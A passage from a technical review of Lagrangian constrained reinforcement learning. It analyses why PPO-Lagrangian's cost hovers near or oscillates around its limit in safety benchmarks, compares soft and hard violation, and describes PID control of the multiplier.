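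The agents in the two CarButton tasks had returns of only 0.1 and 0.4, so their high cost did not come from a successful but reckless policy. The multiplier may not have had time to bring the cost down, because training on the navigation tasks lasted only 3 million steps, less than a tenth as many as in Spoor and colleagues' experiments.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires also tested the Lagrangian method with SAC and TD3, which learn from stored past experience as well as from the current policy's episodes. The results were less consistent. The average cost exceeded 25 on 13 of 22 tasks with SAC and on 16 with TD3, compared with 10 for PPO. SAC's cost on HalfCheetahVelocity was 146.0.

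In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark that runs entirely on graphics processors, which allowed them to train for 500 million steps with ten seeds per task. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, all with a cost limit of 25. They tested each final policy for 128 episodes. Eight of PPO-Lagrangian's 24 average costs were within 10% of the limit, including the only one above it, at 25.3. The other 16 were 20 or lower.

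The low costs are concentrated in the tasks where a robot has to walk without falling. These are half of the tasks, and all 12 costs there were at or below 20.0. In the other half, a robot slides around an arena or an arm reaches for a target, and eight of the 12 costs were between 23 and 25.3. In some of the walking tasks the limit is slack, because ordinary PPO stays under it without a constraint. PPO had costs of 15.0 and 21.8 on the two easier levels of Walker Pathway, where a two-legged robot must avoid stepping into hazard zones. It was also under the limit on the easiest level of Humanoid Height, where a humanoid must move forward under a low ceiling. On the hardest level of Spider Lift, where a six-legged robot must walk with certain feet off the ground, PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 1.4 but a return of 0.0, so it had not learned to walk.

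The way Tomilin and colleagues update the multiplier may explain some of the rest. They compare cost per step with the limit divided by the full episode length, but an episode of a walking task ends early if the robot falls. If a humanoid falls halfway through a 2,000-step episode, a cost of 12.5 equals the permitted rate, although the limit for the episode is 25. The multiplier would then hold the cost well below 25. They do not test this explanation.

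On the hardest level of Walker Pathway, agents trained from scratch finished below the cost limit because they had not found the better policies it allowed. Their cost was 14.8 and their return was 2,076. Tomilin and colleagues also trained ordinary PPO on the task and used its network as the starting point for constrained training. The resulting agents earned more return, and their costs were closer to the limit.

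The counts for all four benchmarks are as follows. Because several of them share tasks and code, the 88 results are not independent.

| Benchmark | Results | More than 20% below the limit | Within 20% | More than 20% above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 26 | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| Spoor and colleagues | 16 | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| Tomilin and colleagues | 24 | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| Moghimi and Ávila Pires | 22 | 1 | 18 | 3 |

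### What a different limit changes

In Spoor and colleagues' experiments, the final cost moved with the limit in every task. On PointGoal1 it went from 9.06 to 25.52 when the limit rose from 10 to 25, and on HopperVelocity it went from 24.54 to 357.75 when the limit rose from 25 to 400. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian at limits of 15, 25 and 35 and also found that it adapted to each limit on every task. If cost ended near 25 for some reason unrelated to the limit, such as the density of hazards, changing the limit would not have changed it.

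*Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports a counterexample from a variant of PPO-Lagrangian trained on the FormulaOne-L2 task. The final cost was 33.8 at a limit of 15 and 40.7 at a limit of 25, and it was also over the limit at 35. The evidence is thin because the runs at limits of 15 and 35 used one seed each and lasted only 1 million steps. Still, the results are a reminder that an adaptive multiplier does not guarantee meeting the limit within a fixed amount of training.

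How much return an agent gains from extra cost depends on the slope of the return-cost frontier. In Spoor and colleagues' estimates, PointCircle1's frontier is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond, while PointButton1's rises at a fairly steady rate throughout. Both shapes are compatible with the theory, which requires that each further unit of allowed cost add no more return than the one before. Tomilin and colleagues found a similar result when they tested limits of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced return much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it.

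For the gradient-updated agents, the return gained per unit of cost varied widely between tasks. On PointGoal1, raising the limit from 10 to 25 increased the return from 6.62 to 22.83, or about one unit of return per unit of cost. On PointButton1, the gain was about 0.27 per unit. On PointCircle1, the return did not increase (42.43 and 41.80), although the cost doubled.

HopperVelocity is the most striking case. At a limit of 25, the agents had a return of 1,682.52 and a cost of 24.54. At a limit of 400, they had almost the same return, 1,682.93, but a cost of 357.75, nearly 15 times as high. This matches the measured frontier, which is flat between costs of about 25 and 300. The estimates of the right multiplier are also consistent with this, at 1.11 for the lower limit and 0.07 for the higher one. A multiplier of 0.07 penalizes cost so little that training barely favors a lower-cost policy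 over a higher-cost one with the same return.

Spoor and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient, so a multiplier of 1 gives the two equal influence on the policy in any task. These multipliers therefore don't measure return per unit of cost. At a limit of 25, the estimated multiplier ranged from 0.73 on PointPush1 to 4.33 on PointButton1. Tightening the limit to 10 raised these values to 2.24 and 7.95.

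Moghimi and Ávila Pires also found that cost rose to the limit with almost no gain in return. They tested an agent they designed, which receives the limit as an input, on the velocity tasks. On HalfCheetahVelocity, raising the limit from 0 to 25 increased the agent's cost from 0.0 to 25.3 but its return only from 3,027 to 3,054. On Walker2dVelocity, cost again rose to about 25, and return fell slightly.

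Spoor and colleagues recommend testing every method at two or three limits per task, chosen from steep and flat regions, because the slope differs so much between tasks and along each frontier. They suggest limits of 15 and 40 for PointGoal1, and 5, 200 and 400 for HopperVelocity. They do not suggest the usual limit of 25 for any of the eight tasks.

### Equal costs, unequal returns

An agent can end training at the cost limit with a policy far from the best the limit allows. In tuning experiments on the easiest level of Point Push, in which the robot pushes a block to a goal, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with 11 combinations of general learning settings, such as the learning rate and the size of PPO's steps. The average cost was between 24.6 and 25.1 in every case, but the return ranged from 4.7 to 81.2.

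The best of these agents had 17 times the return of the worst, but their final costs were nearly the same, at 24.9 and 24.6. On the easiest level of Point Goal, the same combinations gave costs from 23.3 to 25.0 and returns from 31.6 to 37.2. The multiplier regulates cost whether or not the policy is good. By complementary slackness, the best policy has a cost equal to the limit when the limit is binding, but many bad policies have that cost too.

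The same thing happened in Moghimi and Ávila Pires's reruns. On PointPush1, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 1.3 at a cost of 24.3, while their own Lagrangian agent had a return of 20.2 at a cost of 26.3. Their agent builds on SAC, learns the whole distribution of returns and costs, and doesn't observe the budget. On CarPush1, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.4 at a cost of 24.5, and their agent had a return of 13.9 at a cost of 25.3.

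An agent that fails to learn its task can end near zero cost if it hardly moves, as some Doggo agents probably did. It can also end near the limit if it wanders through hazards until the multiplier brings its cost down to 25.

### Averages and single episodes

"Hovering at the limit" describes the agent's average cost, not its cost in a typical episode. Moghimi and Ávila Pires pooled 5,000 test episodes from five runs of their budget-blind Lagrangian agent at a cost limit of 25. On PointGoal1, the average cost was 26.2, and 38.5% of episodes exceeded the limit. Those episodes averaged 58.3, so the other 61.5% averaged about 6.

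Other tasks had a similar split. On CarGoal1, the 29% of episodes over the limit had an average cost of 48.1, and the rest averaged about 7. On Walker2dVelocity, the overall average was 24.4. About a third of the episodes were over the limit and averaged 62.9, while the rest averaged about 5. Some of this spread comes from differences between the five training runs, since one run may have learned a more cautious policy than another.

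## Overshoot and oscillation during training

A run that ends with an average cost of 25 may have spent long stretches of training far above and far below the limit. Stooke and colleagues trained agents with the standard Lagrangian method. In most Safety Gym environments, the cost oscillated, or overshot the limit and settled slowly. On DoggoButton1, where a four-legged robot must press a series of buttons, both cost and return oscillated at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200.

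The swings occur because the multiplier responds late to changes in cost. The multiplier is a running total of past gaps between cost and limit, a method engineers call integral control. While the cost is over the limit, every update adds to the multiplier, even if the cost is already falling. The multiplier therefore peaks when the cost gets back down to the limit.

Suppose the limit is 25, the multiplier's learning rate is 0.035, and the cost follows a smooth wave between 15 and 35 that repeats every 40 batches:

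| Batch | Average cost | Multiplier, compared with its mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25, rising | 2.2 below |
| 10 | 35 | equal |
| 20 | 25, falling | 2.2 above |
| 30 | 15 | equal |
| 40 | 25, rising | 2.2 below |

The multiplier trails the cost by ten batches, a quarter of a cycle. At batch 20 the cost is at the limit, but the multiplier is at its highest and pushes the cost down to 15. At batch 40 the cost is back at the limit, but the multiplier is at its lowest, and the cost climbs to 35. Stooke and colleagues found this quarter-cycle lag in a DoggoButton1 run that oscillated throughout training, and they describe it as typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

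### The first overshoot

PPO-Lagrangian usually starts with a multiplier near zero, and only excess cost can raise it. Under the plain update rule, moving the multiplier from λ_0 to the correct value λ* takes a total excess of

(λ* − λ_0)/η

where η is the multiplier's learning rate. If λ* is 2.5 and η is 0.035, the total is about 71. Three batches at a cost of 50 would supply it, or 14 batches at a cost of 30. A higher starting value or a larger learning rate reduces the required excess.

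When the multiplier reaches λ*, the cost is still above the limit, because the policy has so far been trained with too small a penalty and PPO changes it only in small steps. The multiplier therefore keeps rising past λ*, and the cost then falls below the limit.

The correct value of the Lagrange multiplier can also change during training. Stooke and colleagues point out that the upward pressure on cost changes as the agent gets better at earning reward. A Doggo robot that cannot walk yet enters few hazards, so its multiplier stays at zero. Its first overshoot probably comes when it learns to walk, which may be well into the run.

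### Cycling between two routes

In the two-route example, an exact learner always switches to the best policy for the current multiplier. That policy is the shortcut, with a cost of 40, when the multiplier is below 0.1, and the detour, with a cost of 0, when it is above 0.1. The cost limit is 25.

With a learning rate of 0.001, a batch of shortcuts raises the multiplier by 0.001 × 15 = 0.015, and a batch of detours lowers it by 0.001 × 25 = 0.025. If the multiplier starts at 0.001, the learner takes the shortcut for seven batches, which brings the multiplier to 0.106. After that it repeats the same eight batches forever:

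| Multiplier | 0.106 | 0.081 | 0.096 | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.101 | 0.076 | 0.091 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | detour | shortcut | shortcut | detour | shortcut | detour | shortcut | shortcut |
| Average cost | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The learner takes the shortcut in five of every eight batches. Over a cycle, its cost averages 25 and its return averages 8.5, the same as the best permitted policy. But no checkpoint has a cost of 25. If training stops and the current policy is deployed, it will either exceed the cost limit by 15 or earn 2.5 less return than the best permitted policy.

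A smaller learning rate doesn't stop the oscillation. At 0.0001 the multiplier stays closer to 0.1, but the cost still jumps between 40 and 0, and the first overshoot lasts about 66 batches instead of seven. At a much larger rate of 0.035, one batch of shortcuts lifts the multiplier to about 0.53, and one batch of detours would take it below zero, so the floor holds it at zero. The learner then alternates between the routes, and its cost averages 20.

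PPO would not jump between the routes like this, because it changes the probability of taking the shortcut only gradually. It can still cycle, and a model with a single policy parameter shows when this happens.

### The loop as a damped oscillator

In 1988 John Platt and Alan Barr analysed the same feedback loop in neural networks that solve constrained problems. Stooke and colleagues build on their result, which is easiest to follow in one dimension. Let x be the policy's only parameter. The return is −(a/2)x², which peaks at x = 0 and falls off with curvature a. The excess cost is e = J_C − d = b + cx, where c is the slope of the cost and b is the excess cost of the policy that maximizes return.

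Write β for the policy's learning rate and η for the multiplier's. If each update is small, x and λ change at the rates

x′ = −β(ax + cλ)

λ′ = ηe

The first line moves the policy towards a higher J_R − λJ_C. The second is the multiplier's update rule without the floor. Since e = b + cx, the excess cost changes at the rate e′ = cx′. Differentiating again and substituting both lines gives

e″ + βa·e′ + βηc²·e = 0

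This equation also describes a weight on a spring with friction. The multiplier acts as the spring, pulling the cost towards the limit and carrying it past. The curvature of the return provides the friction. The cost oscillates when the friction is weak compared with the spring, that is, when (βa)² < 4βηc². In terms of the step-size ratio r = η/β, the condition is

r > a²/(4c²)

The damping ratio, a/(2c√r), is the friction divided by the smallest amount that would prevent oscillation. With a = c = 1 and r = 117, a common default, the ratio is about 0.05. If λ could go below zero, each swing would then be about 86% as large as the one before, and after 16 swings they would be about a tenth of their original size.

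Suppose the limit is 25 and training starts from the policy with the highest return, at a cost of 50 and with a multiplier of zero. In this model, the cost first falls to about 3. Without the floor that stops the multiplier from going below zero, the cost then rises to about 44, because a negative multiplier rewards the agent for incurring cost, and it continues to oscillate. With the floor, the multiplier stays at zero while the agent's pursuit of reward drives the cost back up. The multiplier starts to grow again once the cost crosses the limit, and the second overshoot peaks at about 27. The floor therefore removes most of the oscillation that a bad start would cause in this model. Swings that last a whole run, as on DoggoButton1, probably have a continuing cause, such as noise or a change in the correct multiplier during training.

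The model also explains why the two-route example never settles. Its return, 6 + 4p, is linear in the shortcut probability p, so a is zero. With no friction, the loop oscillates at every step-size ratio. Real updates are discrete, which makes the oscillation slightly worse. Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, shows that the swings die out only if ηc² is smaller than a. When a is zero, no learning rate meets that condition, and the swings grow until p reaches 0 or 1 or the multiplier reaches its floor.

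### What a faster multiplier changes

The swings decay at a rate of βa/2 per update. This rate does not depend on the multiplier's learning rate, so raising the learning rate does not make the swings die out in fewer updates. However, the cost swings became shorter and smaller when Stooke and colleagues raised the learning rate.

The two results are compatible. The frequency of the oscillation is about c√(βη), so quadrupling η makes each swing last half as long. It also halves the size of the cost swings, because a multiplier that is wrong by Δ makes the cost swing by about Δc/√r around the limit. A faster multiplier corrects the same error with less excess cost. The multiplier itself still swings by Δ, but twice as often. The policy then has to learn under a penalty weight that keeps changing, and Stooke and colleagues found that very fast multipliers reduced the return.

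The formulas above predict the simulation results in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024), where a larger learning rate made the standard primal-dual method oscillate faster but left the size of the swings unchanged. The policy and the multiplier shared one learning rate in these simulations, so raising it increased the product of the two rates but left their ratio, r, at 1. The frequency depends on the product, and the size of the cost swing depends on the ratio.

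The formulas describe how the loop recovers from a single disturbance. The effect of repeated disturbances is harder to predict because the loop amplifies those that arrive near its natural frequency. Baelde therefore suspects that cost swings first grow and then shrink as the multiplier is updated faster, but has not tested this.

### Step sizes in theory and in practice

Much of the convergence theory for constrained reinforcement learning assumes that the multiplier changes slowly. In a standard construction, which Vivek Borkar published in 2005, the network that estimates future cost and reward learns fastest, the policy learns more slowly, and the multiplier changes slowest. The policy then has time to adapt to each value of the multiplier as if it were fixed. In the model above, this corresponds to an r far below 1, where the model does not oscillate if a and c are of similar size.

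Baelde looked up the default learning rates for PPO-Lagrangian in three widely used libraries:

| Library | Policy | Multiplier | Ratio r |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original Safety Gym agents | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 167 |
| OmniSafe | 0.0003 | 0.035 | 117 |
| SafePO | 0.0003 | 0.035 | 117 |

All three are far on the other side of 1. Developers have a practical reason for this, since a slow multiplier leaves the agent over the limit for a long time. With a = c = 1, the loop stops oscillating at r = 0.25, which is a multiplier learning rate of 0.000075 when the policy learning rate is 0.0003. At that rate, the excess over the limit would have to add up to about 33,000 to raise the multiplier from zero to 2.5. This would take 1,333 batches at a cost of 50, while the Point robot's whole run in Ray and colleagues' experiments lasted about 333 batches.

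The ratios in the table are upper bounds. As Baelde notes, these programs update the multiplier once per batch but take many gradient steps on the policy with the same data. If they took 40, the effective ratio for OmniSafe and SafePO would be about 3 instead of 117, and each swing would be about 38% as large as the last. The loop would still oscillate, but for a much shorter time. The values of a and c matter just as much, and they are set to 1 only for convenience. A neural network has many thousands of parameters, with different curvatures in different directions, and Adam also rescales the steps. The model is more reliable for explaining what causes the swings than for predicting their size.

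### Resonance in a changing environment

So far both updates have used the same slope c, but in practice they use different information about cost. The policy update depends on which actions lead to more cost, so it uses a cost critic, a network trained to predict future cost. The multiplier update requires only a total, so it uses the measured cost of the latest episodes. When the environment changes, the measured cost reflects the change immediately, while the critic lags because it was trained on older data.

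Baelde studies this mismatch in budget pacing for online advertising, where an agent bids for advertising space and must spend a set budget over a day. The same bid buys a different amount of space at 3 a.m. than at 9 p.m., so the effect of the agent's actions on cost follows a daily cycle.

To see why the mismatch matters, let x and λ now stand for the distances of the policy parameter and the multiplier from their correct values. The quantity E = ηx² + βλ² measures how far the loop is from rest. If both updates use the same slope, E changes at the rate

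E′ = −2βηa·x²

This is never positive, even if the slope varies over time, so the loop always loses energy. If the policy update uses a slope c₁ and the multiplier update a slope c₂, the rate gains a term:

E′ = −2βηa·x² + 2βη(c₂ − c₁)·xλ

As x and λ oscillate, their product xλ changes sign at twice the frequency of either one. If the mismatch c₂ − c₁ changes sign in step with xλ, the extra term stays positive and adds energy in every cycle. This effect is called parametric resonance. A child pumps a swing in a similar way, by standing up and crouching twice per cycle.

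The swings grow if the mismatch, as a fraction of the average slope, exceeds about four times the damping ratio. With a = c = 1, that threshold is 2/√r. At r = 1 it is about 2, more than any realistic mismatch, but at r = 100 it is 0.2. In Baelde's simulations at r = 100, the swings died out with a mismatch of 15% and grew at 20%. When both updates used the same slope, the swings died out even though the slope varied by 90%. With OmniSafe's default settings, the most dangerous environmental cycle would last about 970 updates. At one to ten minutes per update, that is between 16 hours and a week, which includes a daily cycle.

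Baelde also trained a Lagrangian version of SAC on a small one-step problem in which the slope of the cost varied by 40% in either direction. At r = 100, the multiplier settled into a large oscillation in all ten runs at the predicted frequency. It oscillated at half the frequency of the environment's cycle, as the theory predicts for this kind of resonance. This happened in none of the ten runs at r = 10. The return at r = 100 fell from 0.248 without the cycle to 0.227 with it, although the average cost stayed within the limit.

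In another version of the agent, the cost critic received the current phase of the cycle as an input, so both updates took the change into account. None of its 75 runs showed the large oscillation, and in the case above it recovered about half of the lost return. Baelde's main recommendation is to base both updates on the same estimate of cost. (PID control also suppressed most of the oscillation, which the linear theory had not predicted.) The drawback of a shared estimate is that the agent meets the limit only as accurately as the critic predicts cost. If the critic underestimates the average cost by 3, an agent with a limit of 25 ends at 28.

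This resonance probably doesn't cause the cost swings in Safety Gym, where the layout changes randomly between episodes but nothing in the task follows a regular cycle. The result is more relevant to agents that keep learning after deployment in places where demand, traffic or weather repeats daily.

### Costs over a whole training run

Most benchmarks report final costs, which are a poor measure of how much costs swung earlier in training. Two sources also report the distribution of costs during training. Ji and colleagues sorted the costs that each algorithm incurred into bands, from "Strongly Unsafe" to "Strongly Safe", and pooled the results over 40 navigation tasks and six velocity tasks. PPO-Lagrangian spent more of its training in both extreme bands than CPO, whose costs stayed closer to the limit.

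This difference is expected from the theory, because CPO has no running total that could carry the cost past the limit. But a narrower range isn't necessarily safer, since CPO's costs were far above the limit in Ray and colleagues' comparison.

Ji and colleagues saw pronounced oscillation in the navigation tasks, which they link to the tasks' randomness. Random layouts make the measured cost noisy, and this noise carries over into the multiplier. With a standard error of 3.5 in the measured cost, as in the earlier calculation for a batch of 30 episodes, the plain rule moves the multiplier by a random amount of about 0.12 per update, even if the policy's true cost is exactly at the limit. When the feedback loop has little damping, these small random changes are enough to sustain the oscillation.

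*Case Study*, a page in the OmniSafe library's documentation, plots the cost of training episodes for several algorithms on four tasks, over 10 million steps and five seeds. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO earned the most reward, but their costs also fluctuated the most, especially PPO-Lagrangian's. P3O, which uses a penalty for exceeding the limit instead of an adaptive multiplier, earned slightly less reward but exceeded the limit in a smaller share of episodes. *Case Study* attributes PPO-Lagrangian's oscillation to the difficulty of choosing the multiplier's starting value and learning rate.

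These plots are weaker evidence of oscillation than they may appear. A distribution has no time axis, so one long overshoot at the start of a run can look the same as repeated swings throughout it. OmniSafe also plots the costs of single episodes, which vary widely even when the policy doesn't change, as they did in Moghimi and Ávila Pires's tests. It left out data more than three standard deviations from the mean, which probably removed some of the worst episodes. Stooke and colleagues' learning curves are better evidence because they show the cost and the multiplier over time in individual runs.

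### Violations that cancel out

A training run can swing widely and still satisfy the usual theoretical guarantee. Researchers distinguish two ways of adding up violations over a run of K policies:

soft violation = max(0, sum of (J_C − d))

hard violation = sum of max(0, J_C − d)

The hard version counts only policies above the limit, so policies below it cannot offset them as they do in the soft version.

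The exact learner in the two-route example shows how far apart soft and hard violation can be. In each cycle of eight batches, five exceed the limit by 15 each and three are below it by 25 each. The soft violation per cycle is 5 × 15 − 3 × 25 = 0, while the hard violation is 5 × 15 = 75, or 7,500 after 800 batches. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* that, in general, soft violation can be zero while hard violation grows in proportion to the length of the run. The reverse cannot happen, because the soft violation is never larger than the hard one.

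Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, drew attention to the gap between hard and soft violation. They analysed four algorithms for small problems in which the agent doesn't know the environment in advance. Two of the algorithms use linear programming to solve the whole constrained problem again before each episode. For these, they proved that the hard violation grows no faster than about the square root of the number of episodes, so the bound for a run 100 times as long is about ten times as large. For the two Lagrangian algorithms, they could prove such a bound only for the soft violation. They doubted that a better proof would extend it to the hard violation, because the underlying optimization method has only the weaker guarantee. Linear programming is impractical for large problems because it needs a variable for every combination of state,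 action and time step.

The plain update rule bounds PPO-Lagrangian's average cost over a whole run, but this bound has the same weakness. A run that alternates between costs of 50 and 0 can satisfy it, just as a run that stays at 25 can.

Müller and colleagues tested whether the cancellation happens in practice, using random problems with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. They made the reward and the constraint conflict, because a randomly drawn constraint was usually easy to satisfy and caused no oscillation. The standard primal-dual method kept violating the constraint throughout the runs, although its average violation shrank. The oscillations died out in a regularized version, which adds the curvature that the standard problem lacks. Müller and colleagues also proved that this version's hard violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

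A bound on hard violation limits how many policies can be badly unsafe. If the total hard violation is 1,000, at most 100 policies can have exceeded the limit by 10 or more. Bounding soft violation doesn't limit that number. Both measures use each policy's average cost, so neither measures violations in single episodes.

The appropriate measure depends on what the cost represents. Zhou and colleagues associate soft violation with budgets and long-run averages. For example, an advertiser who overspends on Monday can spend less on Tuesday. Müller and colleagues note that if a vehicle crashes into a wall, driving too cautiously in the next episode does not undo the damage. They add that even a hard guarantee cannot rule out every violation, because an agent that starts without knowledge of its environment cannot tell that an action is unsafe until it has tried it.

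If all training takes place in simulation, violations during training harm nobody, but a bound on soft violation still doesn't guarantee that the last checkpoint, which is the one people deploy, meets the cost limit.

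## PID control of the multiplier

PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier depends only on the running total of past gaps between cost and limit, so it keeps rising while the cost is already falling. Stooke and colleagues made it also respond to the current gap and the latest rise in cost. This makes it a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, one of the most common control methods in industry. As far as they knew, all earlier methods had updated learned multipliers using only the accumulated gap.

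### The update rule

The designer chooses three non-negative gains, K_P, K_I and K_D. The running total I and the previous cost J_prev start at zero. After each batch of episodes, the program does the following.

1. It measures the average cost, J_C.

2. It computes the error, Δ = J_C − d, which is positive when the cost is over the limit.

3. It computes the rise in cost since the last batch, ∂ = max(0, J_C − J_prev). A fall in cost counts as zero.

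4. It adds the error to the running total and keeps the total from going negative: I ← max(0, I + Δ).

5. It sets the multiplier to λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂).

6. It stores J_C as the new J_prev.

The policy update is then the same as in PPO-Lagrangian. If K_P and K_D are zero, the multiplier update is the plain rule with a learning rate of K_I.

The floor in step 4 matters after a long stretch of low cost. Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost stays at 5 for ten batches. Without the floor, the total would fall to −200, and bringing it back to zero would take eight batches at a cost of 50.

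The following example uses a limit of 25, with K_I = 0.02 and K_P = K_D = 0.04. The batch before the first one had a cost of 25, and the running total starts at zero.

| Batch | Average cost | Error | Running total | Rise | λ, integral term only | λ, all three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 35 | 15 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 40 | 15 | 50 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
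| 4 | 30 | 5 | 55 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 20 | −5 | 50 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

With only the integral term, the multiplier is still rising in batch 4, when the cost is nearly back at the limit. With all three terms, it peaks together with the cost in batch 2 and then falls, although the cost stays over the limit for two more batches. (In a real run the two rules would soon lead to different costs. The table uses the same costs for both to make the comparison simple.)

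Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, worked out when the multiplier falls while the constraint is still violated. With only the proportional and integral terms, this happens if the new error is less than K_P/(K_P + K_I) times the previous one. In the example, that fraction is two thirds. The error fell from 25 to 15, or 60% of its previous value, in batch 3, so the multiplier fell too.

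Measured costs are noisy, so a controller that reacts to every rise will often react to chance. Stooke and colleagues smoothed both new terms by giving each new measurement a weight of 5% in the proportional term and 10% in the derivative term. They also measured the rise in cost over 15 batches (about 200,000 steps) instead of one. The "present" error in the proportional term is therefore an average over roughly the last 20 batches. They trained separate critics for reward and cost because a single critic for the combined score would go out of date every time the multiplier jumped.

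### How the new terms change the oscillation

The one-dimensional model of the previous section shows what the proportional term does. There, β is the policy's learning rate, a is the curvature of the return, c is the slope of the cost and e is the excess cost. The multiplier's learning rate is now K_I, and the proportional term adds K_P·e′ to the rate at which the multiplier changes:

λ′ = K_I·e + K_P·e′

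The same substitution as before gives

e″ + β(a + K_P·c²)·e′ + βK_I·c²·e = 0

The spring is unchanged, but the friction has grown from βa to β(a + K_P·c²). At rest, e′ and e″ are zero, so e is too. The cost still settles at the limit d, whatever K_P is.

With a = c = 1 and a step-size ratio of 117, each swing in the plain loop is about 86% as large as the one before. A K_P of 1 reduces this to 75%, and a K_P of 5 to 40%. The loop doesn't oscillate when K_P is above about 20.6.

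The proportional term matters most when the problem has no damping of its own, as in the choice between two routes, where a is zero. The slope c is 40 there, because the average cost is 40 times the probability of taking the shortcut. With a policy learning rate of 0.0003 and a K_I of 0.035, a K_P of about 0.54 is enough to stop the oscillation, and a learner that makes gradual policy changes settles on taking the shortcut 62.5% of the time. But if K_P is above about 4, each correction is more than twice the error, and the swings grow.

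No gain helps the exact learner, because even a smooth multiplier only makes it switch between costs of 0 and 40.

Stooke and colleagues show that in a real policy, which has many parameters, the proportional term adds damping only in the direction that changes the cost and never reduces damping in any other direction. An older remedy, a penalty on the square of the violation, adds the same damping, but it also introduces a second term that can reduce damping, and it requires changing the policy's objective.

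In the one-dimensional model, the derivative term divides the speed at which the cost rises by 1 + βK_D·c². It does not slow a fall in cost, because step 3 counts falls as zero. Stooke and colleagues leave out this floor in their general analysis. They find that the derivative term weakens both the spring and the friction, and they warn that the term may be prone to instability.

Momentum, a standard way to speed up training by carrying over part of the previous step, has the opposite effect to the proportional term. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that momentum on the multiplier is equivalent to PI control with a negative, smoothed proportional gain, which removes damping from the loop. At the common momentum setting of 0.9, this negative gain is nine times as large as K_I. Adam, which SafePO uses to update PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier, includes momentum. When Sohrabi and colleagues tested Adam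 and other standard optimizers on a small classification problem with known multipliers, all of them oscillated, and only PI control reached the correct values.

### The pull from below the limit

When the cost is under the limit, the error is negative and the proportional term lowers the multiplier immediately. In batch 5 of the example, the cost fell to 20, and the multiplier dropped by 0.5 with all three terms, compared with 0.1 with the integral term alone. A lower multiplier penalizes shortcuts less, so the agent is more likely to take them again and its cost returns to the limit sooner, which is the correct behavior if the limit is a setpoint.

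Only the derivative term is biased toward caution, because it adds to the multiplier when the cost rises but subtracts nothing when the cost falls. It is zero when the cost is steady, so it cannot hold the cost below the limit for long. Noise in the measured cost makes the term positive on average even when the true cost is steady, but the integral term shrinks to compensate unless it has already reached zero.

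In an image-recognition experiment, Sohrabi and colleagues trained networks in which each layer could keep at most 30% of its connections. With the plain rule, the multipliers grew too large and the layers kept fewer connections than allowed, ending between 5.2 and 27.8 percentage points under the limit, which made the networks less accurate. With PI control, every layer ended between 1.7 points under the limit and 0.1 points over it, and training accuracy rose from 92.0% to 95.1%.

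In that task, staying under the limit has no benefit. If the cost counts collisions, the same precision is less desirable, because a better controller removes periods of unusually low cost as well as periods of excess cost.

### Experiments in Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues added the controller to PPO and tested it on four Safety Gym tasks. Ordinary PPO far exceeded every cost limit they used, so the limits did restrict the agents. They tuned the gains by hand, partly to show that this was easy.

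With K_I = 0.01, the plain method oscillated on DoggoButton1 at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 1 removed the oscillation, and the return stayed high. The comparison shows only single runs, but the oscillation disappeared at all four limits.

Stooke and colleagues ran a more systematic test on DoggoGoal2, in which the robot must reach goals on a more cluttered floor. At a cost limit of 50, they varied K_I over several orders of magnitude with K_P at 0, 0.25 and 1, and averaged four runs at each setting. Without the proportional term, a high K_I removed the cost oscillations but reduced the return. With K_P at 0.25 or 1, most oscillations shrank to the level of the noise once K_I was above 0.0001, and returns stayed relatively high as long as K_I was below 0.1, which leaves a workable range of three orders of magnitude.

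To compare settings, they plotted each one's final return against its hard violation, which counts only costs above the limit. PI control reached combinations of high return and low violation that the plain method did not reach at any K_I. This is stronger evidence for PI control than smooth cost curves are, since a fast enough integral term alone also produces those.

Hard violation also fell on PointGoal1 at a limit of 25, CarButton1 at 50 and DoggoButton1 at 200. The improvement again held for K_I below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference.

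### Why a fast integral term loses return

The proportional term might be unnecessary if a high K_I removes the oscillation by itself. Stooke and colleagues examined the loss of return on DoggoButton1 at a limit of 200 over 40 million steps. They compared integral control alone, at K_I values of 0.001 and 0.1, with PI control at a K_I of 0.001.

The fast integral term kept the cost under control but made the multiplier swing between extremes. Under the rule in step 5, with a K_I of 0.1, a single batch with a cost 50 over the limit adds 5 to the multiplier. If the multiplier was at zero, this raises the weight on cost in the policy update from 0 to 83%. A few batches under the limit can then bring the multiplier back to zero. The agent spends some updates learning almost only to avoid cost and others learning almost only from reward. Stooke and colleagues attribute the lower return to these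 fluctuations.

Under PI control, the multiplier stayed relatively steady despite the noise, so the agent could learn from reward at every update. The cost oscillated a little more than with the fast integral term, but the return was higher.

### Slowing the approach to the limit

On the same task, adding the derivative term removed the overshoot that remained with integral-only and PI control. It also slowed the rise in cost while the agent was still under the limit, which the plain method cannot do. Stooke and colleagues consider this useful for systems that learn during operation, because people monitoring them would have more time to intervene.

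Two further tests raised the limit after 5 million steps, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 on CarButton1. The agents still came to use the larger allowance, but the derivative term made their costs rise more gradually and with less overshoot.

### Gains that do not depend on the reward scale

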